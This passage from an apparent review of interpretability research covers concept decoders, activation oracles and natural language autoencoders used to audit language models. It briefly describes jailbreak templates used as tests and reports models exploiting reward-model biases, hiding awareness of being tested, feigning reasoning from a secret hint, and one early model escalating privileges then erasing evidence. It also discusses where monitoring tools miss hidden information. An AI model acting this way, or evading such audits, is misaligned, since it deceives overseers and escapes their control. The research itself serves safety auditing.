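W has 32,768 rows, one for each concept, so Wa + b is a list of 32,768 scores. TopK keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero. E turns those 16 numbers into a vector v. The second half, the decoder, receives v in place of a token's vector. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a LoRA adapter, much as in LatentQA, but LatentQA's decoder receives the activations themselves.

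E's output goes into the decoder, while an SAE's dictionary maps back into the subject model's activation space. Training therefore does not intervene on the subject model, as with activation oracles.

Most of the training uses web text. The subject model reads a passage, the encoder compresses the model's activations on one stretch of it, and the decoder predicts what comes next without seeing that stretch. The researchers then fine-tune the tool on SynthSys, a dataset of questions about users' attributes.

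The encoder isn't given the question. If it were, it could learn to work out the answer and pass it on through an arbitrary concept, so that concept 7 meant "yes" for one question and "no" for another. Without the question, it has to produce a list that is useful for many questions, which should push it towards general concepts with stable meanings. An investigator can also read the list before asking anything. Like an oracle, the decoder may still draw a conclusion that the subject model never drew, but the list might show the clues behind that conclusion.

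Limiting the encoder to 16 concepts per token does not by itself prevent text inversion. Choosing 16 concepts out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits per token, even without their strengths, whereas identifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary takes only 17. A simple linear encoder won't use all of that capacity, but the task rewards inversion, because the best clue to what follows a stretch of text is usually the text itself. Several of the learned concepts seem to record particular words. One is described as "the word 'purse' or 'handbag'", and another concerns the token "Cowbell" in phrases such as "cowbell music festivals".

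### Predicting the text or matching the subject model

The decoder could learn to predict either the words that actually follow or the subject model's own predictions. With p_D for the decoder's probabilities and p_S for the subject model's, the two losses are

text loss = −Σ ln p_D(actual next token)

matching loss = Σ KL(p_S, p_D)

where each sum runs over the tokens that follow. Suppose the subject model gives "Paris" 90% and "Rome" 10%, but the passage continues with "Rome". The text loss falls as the decoder gives "Rome" a higher probability. The matching loss is lowest when the decoder copies the 90% and 10%.

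Huang and colleagues expected the matching loss to work better because it contains more information about the subject model. But in training runs of 18 million tokens, it seemed to make the concepts' interpretability scores level off earlier, so they kept the text loss.

The subject model's behaviour plays no direct part in the main stage of training, because someone else wrote the passages and the model contributes only its activations. On ordinary web text, the difference between predicting the text and predicting the model's behaviour is small, since a good language model's predictions are close to what people write. The difference could matter in an audit, for the same reason as with output-preserving SAEs. If the subject model wrongly predicts "Paris", the text loss does not reward the decoder for predicting "Paris" too.

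### Four encoders on the same data

To find out how much the objective matters, the researchers trained four kinds of encoder on the same data.

| Encoder | What its training rewards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | Recovering the activations |
| SAE trained on KL divergence, same tokens | Keeping the subject model's predictions unchanged at the tokens whose activations it replaces |
| SAE trained on KL divergence, later tokens | Keeping the subject model's predictions unchanged on the text that follows |
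| Concept decoder's encoder | Helping the decoder predict the text that follows |

The two SAEs trained on KL divergence use the end-to-end idea described earlier. The second is the closest match to the concept decoder, because in both, information is useful only if it reaches later tokens. The subject model itself makes the predictions for this SAE, whereas a trained copy makes them for the concept decoder.

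The researchers scored the concepts with a description test, as in the work on SAEs. The encoders trained on predictions did well when few concepts could be active at once. But their scores levelled off at around 72 million tokens of training, when ordinary SAEs with 50 active concepts overtook them. Those SAEs had a different objective and a looser limit on active concepts, so either or both could explain their higher scores.

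The plateau comes early compared with typical SAE training, which Karvonen's figures for SAE fine-tuning imply takes between 250 million and 5 billion tokens. It also affected encoders with quite different designs, which suggests that the prediction signal they share causes it, not the decoder. This may be because a few broad facts about a passage account for most of what can be predicted about its continuation, so once the encoder supplies those, rarer concepts lower the loss very little. Huang and colleagues think that richer objectives or better architectures may be needed to get past the plateau.

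Another difficulty is that many of the 32,768 concepts stopped activating during training unless the loss included a term to revive them. The researchers also tried rescaling the encoder's directions and gradually tightening the limit on active concepts, but neither helped. A standard remedy from SAE training would have doubled the number of passes through the decoder.

Although the ordinary SAE's concepts scored better, a decoder trained to read them from the SAE's frozen encoder answered questions about users less accurately than a decoder trained together with its encoder. The training objective that produces the most readable concepts for people may therefore differ from the one that produces the most useful input for a question-answering model.

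Training with the bottleneck also seems to improve the decoder. The researchers removed the bottleneck after training and fed in the raw activations, which gave the tool the same architecture as a LatentQA decoder. On questions about users, removing the bottleneck helped after 18 million tokens of pretraining but hurt after 36 or 72 million, presumably because the encoder had by then learned to pass on what the decoder needed. On the jailbreak test below, the version without the bottleneck beat a LatentQA decoder trained on the same data. Working from separate concepts during training may teach a decoder to attend to finer details.

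### Jailbreaks, secret hints and injected concepts

Huang and colleagues tested the tool on three kinds of unusual behaviour, none of which appeared in its fine-tuning data.

For the first test, the researchers wrote jailbreaks for 50 actions that Llama normally refuses to explain, such as building a bomb. They used three templates. In Dream, the user asks the model to complete a story about a student who dreams of a lesson on the subject. Distractors puts the request between an inspirational platitude and a cookie recipe. 3 Words splits the action into single words and spreads them over a role-play. The researchers kept only prompts that had succeeded at least once in ten attempts. They gave the decoder the activations from each prompt, asked what the assistant was thinking about, and counted the answers that named the harmful action.

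On average, concept decoders named it more often than either a LatentQA decoder or Llama itself when asked about the conversation. The gap was widest on Dream, at 50% against less than 30% for every other method. The bottleneck greatly reduced the score on 3 Words, the hardest template, and removing it more than tripled that score. Allowing 32 concepts instead of 16 helped, but allowing 64 could lower the scores because the decoder's training had not included such long lists. More pretraining steadily improved the scores, though on 3 Words the tool began to work only at about 72 million tokens.

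These numbers are limited evidence that the decoder can detect jailbreaks. Every test prompt was a successful jailbreak, so a decoder that named the bomb whether or not the model was going to comply would score just as well. In Dream, the prompt contains the full action as the title of the lesson, so a decoder could recover it by inversion. 3 Words is harder because the decoder has to put the pieces together, but it might do this itself even if the subject model hadn't.

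The second test asked for the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers, which Llama can't give correctly without help. The prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told the model to pretend it had worked the number out. When asked afterwards, Llama usually followed this instruction and made up a clever method. The concept decoder without its bottleneck was best at revealing the hint, closely followed by the LatentQA decoder. With a bottleneck of 16 concepts, the concept decoder had little success until it had trained on 72 million tokens.

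Inversion is an even more obvious explanation here. The decoder's input came from a message containing the word "shortcut", and the question was whether the assistant was using any shortcuts. One of the LatentQA decoder's answers was just that the question had given the answer, and it quoted the number. The comparison with Llama is also unfair, because Llama's prompt included an instruction to keep the secret. A better control would include hints that the model ignores, such as an answer it could produce without the hint, and test whether the decoder can distinguish them from hints the model uses.

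The injected-concept test avoids the problem because the concept doesn't appear in the text Llama reads, so recovering that text would not reveal it. The researchers took 58 concepts, such as trumpets, betrayal and denim, from an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. For each one, they wrote two short passages, one about the concept and one not, and subtracted the activations to get a direction. They then steered Llama's activations along that direction while it read the message "Hi." and asked whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts.

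The concept decoder named the right concept much more often than the LatentQA decoder or Llama, although it had never trained on steered activations. With enough pretraining, it did as well with the bottleneck as without. These results are the best evidence that the tool reads activations, but a strong, constant push along one direction is easier to read than a goal that a model has learned. Even the activation oracles that failed on subtler questions could detect steering towards pirate talk.

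The same experiment also compared the concept decoder's encoder with the researchers' best SAE as dictionaries of concepts. For each injected direction, the researchers looked up the 16 most similar directions in each dictionary and asked a language model whether their descriptions fitted. Both dictionaries reliably offered at least one related concept, but the SAE offered more concepts that were directly relevant. The researchers concede that ordinary SAEs may still be the best dictionary for studying a model's activations. Investigators therefore have a clear reason to switch to the concept decoder if they want answers to questions, but not if they want to browse for unexpected concepts.

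### Using the concepts to check an answer

The concept list was meant to let people check the decoder's answers. Huang and colleagues tested this on 50 harmful requests that Llama refused. Its stated reason was usually to protect the user. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description including "legal or formal contexts".

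The paper treats the agreement as independent evidence because a separate process wrote the descriptions. But the decoder takes those same concepts as input, so any encoder error affects both sources. The description also includes full stops, which appear in almost any text, and requests about robbing banks and forging passports would activate legal concepts even in a model whose refusals were based only on the user's welfare. The list makes the decoder's claim less surprising but doesn't show why Llama refused. A first test would be to suppress the legal concept's direction in Llama and count refusals.

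In a second case, an intervention outside the decoder's training supports its explanation. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, so the decoder had pointed to a real cause.

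Another limit is that training makes concepts readable by the decoder, which is only a rough stand-in for a person. For example, after "Fibonacci" was injected, the decoder could produce text about the Fibonacci sequence and the golden ratio, but one of the 16 closest concepts was described as relating to blank tokens in arrays. Other concepts on that list may have fitted better. But if the encoder and decoder use concepts in ways that the written descriptions miss, a person who reads the list will not know what information the decoder got from it.

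### Three views of what a tool is for

The purpose of interpretability determines whether a more readable dictionary or a better question-answerer counts as progress. In December 2025, three researchers published different views of that purpose.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends that researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, find a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers would try prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probes before any method that needs a new tool. The team says that it spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs, but that this work taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. Perfect reconstruction would have been informative, but nobody knew how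 to interpret a smaller error.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not beat it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such a direction might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would cause bad behaviour rather than reveal it, but doubts that this happened here.

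On the pragmatic view, a tool is worth using if it beats simpler methods on a task that matters, and no training objective is good in itself. A researcher who already has a clear target should collect a dataset for it. The team also warns that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

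Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the overall picture can mislead. Gao likens fuller understanding to using a proper debugger, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects this understanding to remain useful for later models, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working.

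Gao argues that this programme does have feedback. One test replaces a model's activations with activations simulated from written explanations and checks whether performance is preserved. Another checks whether a proposed circuit, the set of parts said to produce a behaviour, is necessary and sufficient when everything else is altered. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and make them stricter as the methods improve.

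Gao therefore thinks a loss should favour simple mechanisms that survive ablation. The OpenAI work Gao describes applies this to the subject model itself, by training new language models with sparse connections. Researchers can then use about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours that would once have needed a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. These results are for models trained to be interpretable, but Gao expects the methods to extend to existing models and counts parameter decomposition among the promising alternatives.

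A commenter on Gao's essay objected that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Ablations are also hard to interpret, because other parts of a model can compensate when an experimenter removes one. The commenter saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is reduced to finding more robust answers.

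The concept decoder is meant to illustrate Steinhardt's view that another AI should do the work of understanding a model. On this view, researchers should pick a task that a system could do well only by learning something important about the subject model's internals, train an assistant on it with as much data and computation as possible, and make what it learns available to people. Besides predicting the results of interventions, the assistant might learn to name the neurons whose removal would stop a described behaviour, with a penalty for affecting unrelated behaviours. Steinhardt values sparse concepts because people can inspect them, whether or not they match the directions the model uses, and would be happy to replace them with something more structured, such as logical formulas.

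The three disagree most sharply about approximation error. Gao wants to reduce it under increasingly strict tests. Google DeepMind thinks that even attempts at complete reverse-engineering should be judged by their results on tasks. Steinhardt makes the task the training objective, which makes success measurable but lets the assistant use any shortcut the task allows. *Predictive Concept Decoders* argues that competence at a well-chosen task implies understanding. That is plausible for predicting interventions but much less so for predicting web text, where an assistant can do well largely by recovering the input.

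The two approaches overlap more in practice. Proxy tasks can test understanding, as auditing games do, and the pragmatists would welcome a complicated method that performed best. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which Nanda co-wrote, applied the pragmatists' standard to another tool trained end to end. It attributed the poor results to the training data and methods rather than a fundamental limit, and suggested rewarding oracles for expressing uncertainty.

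### A retrieval agent with no training

Steinhardt's programme depends on trained tools continuing to improve with scale. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether such tools find anything that couldn't easily be looked up in their training data. They describe an SAE or an oracle as a lossy database, a compressed copy of many activations and the texts that produced them. They built an agent that searches an uncompressed database instead.

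Their database holds 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the surrounding text. Given an unknown activation a, the agent retrieves the most similar entries and reads their texts. If they are all about music, it averages their activations to get a direction u of length 1, and removes that direction:

a′ = a − (u·a)u

It then searches again with a′, which may turn up texts about record sales or stage lighting. The agent, based on the small model GPT-4o mini, never receives the text that produced the original activation. It returns the directions with its conclusions, so a person can test them by steering or probing.

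On Gemma-2-9B, the agent achieved 1.6 to 1.9 times the coverage of a public SAE and a released activation oracle when listing the main concepts in a passage. It was also better at telling whether a named concept was present, with an AUROC 0.10 above the oracle's on examples chosen to be confusing, such as code that handles data structures but never mentions JSON. Its steering scores were about ten times the SAE's.

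The passage test used activations averaged over a whole text, which may be unlike anything the oracle had trained on. The agent also struggled with summaries of Congressional bills until the researchers added legal documents to the database. Balasubramanian and Feizi count being able to fix the problem this way as an advantage, since an SAE or oracle would need retraining. But someone has to notice the gap first, and in an audit for an unknown goal, auditors may not know which documents are missing.

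They did not test concept decoders, so the result doesn't show that a trained bottleneck is unnecessary. It does set a baseline, which a concept decoder can't meet just by improving with more data, because a database does that too. The injected-concept test would be a good way to compare the two tools, since the message "Hi." gives neither of them any text to recover.

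## Natural language autoencoders: reconstructing activations from text

Activation oracles and concept decoders answer questions, so an investigator has to think of the right one. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in English without being asked a question. Like an ordinary SAE, an NLA is trained to reconstruct the activation, but it represents the activation as a few short paragraphs instead of a list of feature strengths.

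### One model describes and another rebuilds

An NLA has two halves, both adapted from the subject model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor, a copy of the subject model that stops at the layer under study, reads only the description and produces a guess ĥ at the activation. The training program scales both vectors to length 1 and computes

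loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2·cos(h, ĥ)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A perfect guess scores 0, and a guess at right angles to h scores 2.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves ĥ closer to h at each step. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients don't pass through the choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and training makes the descriptions with below-average loss more probable. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models explained 60 to 80% of the variance in those models' activations.

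A description can reveal something the model hasn't written yet. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model's next line ended with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse and cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two reconstructed activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

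### Keeping the descriptions readable

The loss rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, including gibberish. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Anthropic uses two safeguards against this.

Training starts with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. For a passage that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", one feature was the need to finish the name of Korea's Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the lists. This stage alone explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. But the lists are guesses about what the activations contain, since Opus 4.5 saw only the text.

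The other safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from the style it learned at the start. Leaving out some details of scaling, reinforcement learning tries to maximise

−loss − β·KL(current verbaliser, verbaliser after the supervised start)

The KL divergence compares the two verbalisers' probabilities for each next token. A private code would need words the original verbaliser would rarely choose, so it would raise the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set β to 0.01 when training NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B.

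To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Text inversion is harder to rule out. Descriptions sometimes quote the input, although they are too short to copy all of it. Bazzani and Mossing found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for one of their NLAs. A verbaliser could therefore get much of its reward by recovering the end of the input. Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA copied fewer than three tokens in a row on average, but it could still paraphrase the input.

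### The auditing game without the training data

In the original auditing game, the winning teams could search training data that documented the biases the model was exploiting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replayed the game with automated auditors based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text only. To win, an auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

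In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA on the answer. Some descriptions labelled the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases" or similar. The NLA's training text didn't include the fictitious study of those biases, but the NLA started from the audited model, which had already learned about the study. Training apparently taught the verbaliser to put that knowledge into words. A developer auditing its own model could also start its NLA from a copy of that model.

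A success rate of 12 to 15% is low. If runs succeed independently, ten runs would have a 72 to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report, but the auditor would have to recognise it among the wrong ones. It also helped that the researchers used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often named particular biases but didn't mention reward models. An auditor who didn't know the goal might have to train several NLAs to find the right layer.

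The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors discovered. It mainly helped them work out the cause of a habit they had already seen.

### Readings of evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. They chose 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model check whether the description for any of those tokens referred to a test or benchmark.

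Anthropic reports signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations. Ten of the 16 evaluations had a rate above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

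These percentages don't estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. One description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also misses awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside these remarks didn't mention the suspicion.

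Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect that belief. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a direction associated with being tested raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered them. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

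Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. The state might, for instance, represent a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. One of the published examples of awareness fits their objection, since its description was only that a task matched the format of SWE-bench. The steering results are harder to explain this way, because the direction came from comparing two matched prompts, only one of which included an announcement of a test.

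### Audits before release

Anthropic's researchers also use NLAs to investigate particular incidents. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the model began its answer, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. An investigator with an activation oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's native language.

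Bazzani and Mossing describe two further uses of NLAs from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The transcript already showed these actions, but the NLA's description added a motive, avoiding detection, which is much harder to verify. Researchers also ran NLAs on Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found episodes in which it seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

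An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. When Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, averaging over the invented passage made the descriptions more likely to indicate that it was invented. But averaging made secret words harder to find, because they show up mostly at the start of the model's answer.

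### Confabulation and usefulness rise together

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the input. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6: 64% of claims about a text's theme are true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes.

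Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This suggests that further training should reduce confabulation, but the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat in their runs.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They used Anthropic's recipe to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and had a judge model check every claim in the explanations against the input text. Their confabulation index combines the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects. Its correlation with the variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

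Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and half of this index measures poor writing. But the share of bad claims and the share of text they occupied also rose, by as much as 11 percentage points. The check can be too strict, since it counts a true statement about the model's own reasoning as unsupported if the statement isn't in the input. It rejected more than 75% of claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

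Over the same period, the descriptions became more useful. Lek and colleagues asked the judge questions about pairs of similar inputs, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They divided the probability it gave the right answer after reading the matching description by the probability it gave that answer after reading the other input's description. The typical ratio rose from about 2 or 3 at the supervised start to between 3 and 11 within a few hundred steps.

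One example in the paper shows how an invented detail might still help reconstruction. The input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA for Qwen gave him several false names, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". "Ellzell" has the same ending as "Grizzell", which may have brought the reconstructor closer to the right activation.

### Information that point reconstruction ignores

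Lek and colleagues also showed that the loss can give no credit for true information. In their example, an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

Suppose the reconstructor has no description and guesses that the activation points right. Its squared error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if left, and 2 if up or down, for an average of 2. Now suppose it is given a correct description, that the activation is horizontal. The error of the same guess is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the average is still 2. No other guess does better in either case, so the description rules out half the possibilities without improving the reward.

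In general, the lowest average loss for a given description is

2 − 2‖m‖

where m is the average of all activations that the description fits. A more informative description earns nothing extra if it leaves that average unchanged.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

noisy copy = a·h + b·ε

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set the proportions of signal and noise. Suppose the activation points right but the noisy copy lies midway between right and up. Without the description, the best estimate is also midway, at about (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. If the description is "horizontal", the reconstructor can rule out the upward direction, and the error falls almost to zero.

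The verbaliser's reward adds up the errors in estimating the noise over a range of noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

where ε̂ is the estimated noise and λ is the logarithm of a²/b², which runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost all signal). In the example, the horizontal description earns about ln 2, or 0.69, more than an uninformative one.

The table compares the two kinds of training. Accuracy is the judge's average score on 12 questions about properties of the input, such as its topic or tense. The behaviour score measures how well the judge predicted whether the subject model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Both scores are out of 100.

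| Subject model | Training | Accuracy | Behaviour score | Bad claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Point reconstruction | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Point reconstruction | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Point reconstruction | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
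| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduces confabulation with little loss of usefulness, but most claims still fail the check. It's also unclear why it works. The four-direction example explains how reconstruction can miss true information, but it doesn't explain why reconstruction would encourage false details, and nobody has measured how often real activations resemble the example. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the result.

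### Auditing scores over training

Bazzani and Mossing tracked Qwen3-8B's NLAs over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, using tasks closer to an auditor's work. In one task, the model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then another with a wrong option marked. If the model answered that last question wrongly, the NLA's output had to show whether the mark was the cause. The researchers knew whether the mark was the cause because they had also run the question without it.

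Every score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the task scores diverged, although reconstruction kept improving. The last column gives Bazzani and Mossing's suggested explanation.

| What the NLA had to reveal | After 100 steps | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word, or a concept added by steering | Kept improving for most of training | Rewarded but not yet fully learned |
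| Whether a misleading mark caused an error | No further gain | Perhaps absent from the activations |
| The age of a blog's author | No further gain | Perhaps absent from the activations |
| When someone wrote a passage from a book | Fell | Present but not rewarded |
| How the model solved a maths problem | Fell | Present but not rewarded |

The training objective may explain the falling scores. Training rewards the verbaliser for helping to rebuild one activation, within a limit of 150 tokens. Late in training, the verbaliser may replace a remark about the model's method with something that helps reconstruction more, such as a quotation from the input.

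For the misleading mark, Bazzani and Mossing also cite a null result on predicting the effects of prompt edits. But Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. In those models, at least, the activations contained information that the NLA left out.

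Bazzani and Mossing then added factual accuracy to the verbaliser's reward, using a judge model to score each description from 1 to 9. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer but the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge described an "academic event or presentation announcement" with some connection to Korean language or culture.

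Using the factual reward for only the last 50 steps worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate and descriptions became only slightly vaguer, but the NLA got worse at detecting concepts added by steering. The researchers combined this with activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier tokens. The resulting NLA beat the original on most tasks, but still showed no gain on the author's age or the misleading mark.

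An auditor may have easier ways to get some of this information. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing facts about an author from NLA descriptions than from the text itself, which suggests that its activations contain knowledge it can't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source.

### Starting from false descriptions

Since the supervised start depends on another model's guesses, Zhang and Turner tested how much those guesses matter. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B but changed the guesses that Claude supplied. In one run, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the descriptions in fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It took up space and, because it was always the same, didn't help the reconstructor.

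That is reassuring about irrelevant additions, but the same pressure could also remove true statements. If a hidden goal left the same trace in every activation, the reconstructor could learn to add that trace even when the text didn't mention the goal, so having the verbaliser mention it wouldn't improve the reconstruction. The blind spots in activation oracles seem to have a similar cause. The auditing game shows that this omission doesn't always happen, perhaps because that goal's trace varied from token to token.

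Comparing the fine-tuned model with its original might avoid the problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs trained on original models to describe the difference between the original's activations and those of a version hiding a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models, and could do so from tokens before the user's prompt. They also found that the verbalisers give sensible descriptions of sums and differences of activations. When they combined activations for word analogies, as in king − man + woman, 80–87% of descriptions named the expected word and almost none named the subtracted one. The method was less accurate than the best existing techniques at detecting emergent misalignment, and it requires access to the original model.

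In their most revealing run, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every guess false. The table compares the resulting NLA with an ordinary one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many claims were plausible, meaning true of the input text.

| Supervised start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
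| False guesses | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

So an NLA can reconstruct activations almost as well when nearly all the claims in its text are false. One reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA on only the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, which describes the last token, and it explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

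These results come from a small, older model with only 20,000 training documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more plausible claims, even though it explains less of the variance (61%). The Qwen results are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of larger NLAs, but the comparison also confirms that variance explained isn't a useful measure of whether an NLA's claims are true.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

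Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem would remain even if every claim about the input were correct. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains its role. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. The loss rewards words for moving ĥ towards h, whether or not they correctly describe what h does.

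Denamganaï gives a mathematical version of this argument. If the verbaliser swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, reconstruction would be just as good, but a person reading the description would draw the opposite conclusion. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that people will understand a description correctly. The supervised start and the KL penalty make such a blatant swap unlikely, but the loss itself doesn't prevent it.

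Denamganaï also tested how well descriptions separate true accounts from false ones, on a scale from 0% (no better than with mismatched descriptions) to 100% (a perfect ranking). With Qwen2.5-7B's NLA, readers of the activation or its description scored 58 to 74% at identifying which conversation an account was about. A judge model using the descriptions scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at telling a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. The same judge scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. It scored only 19% with an activation oracle's answers, so the weakness isn't specific to reconstruction.

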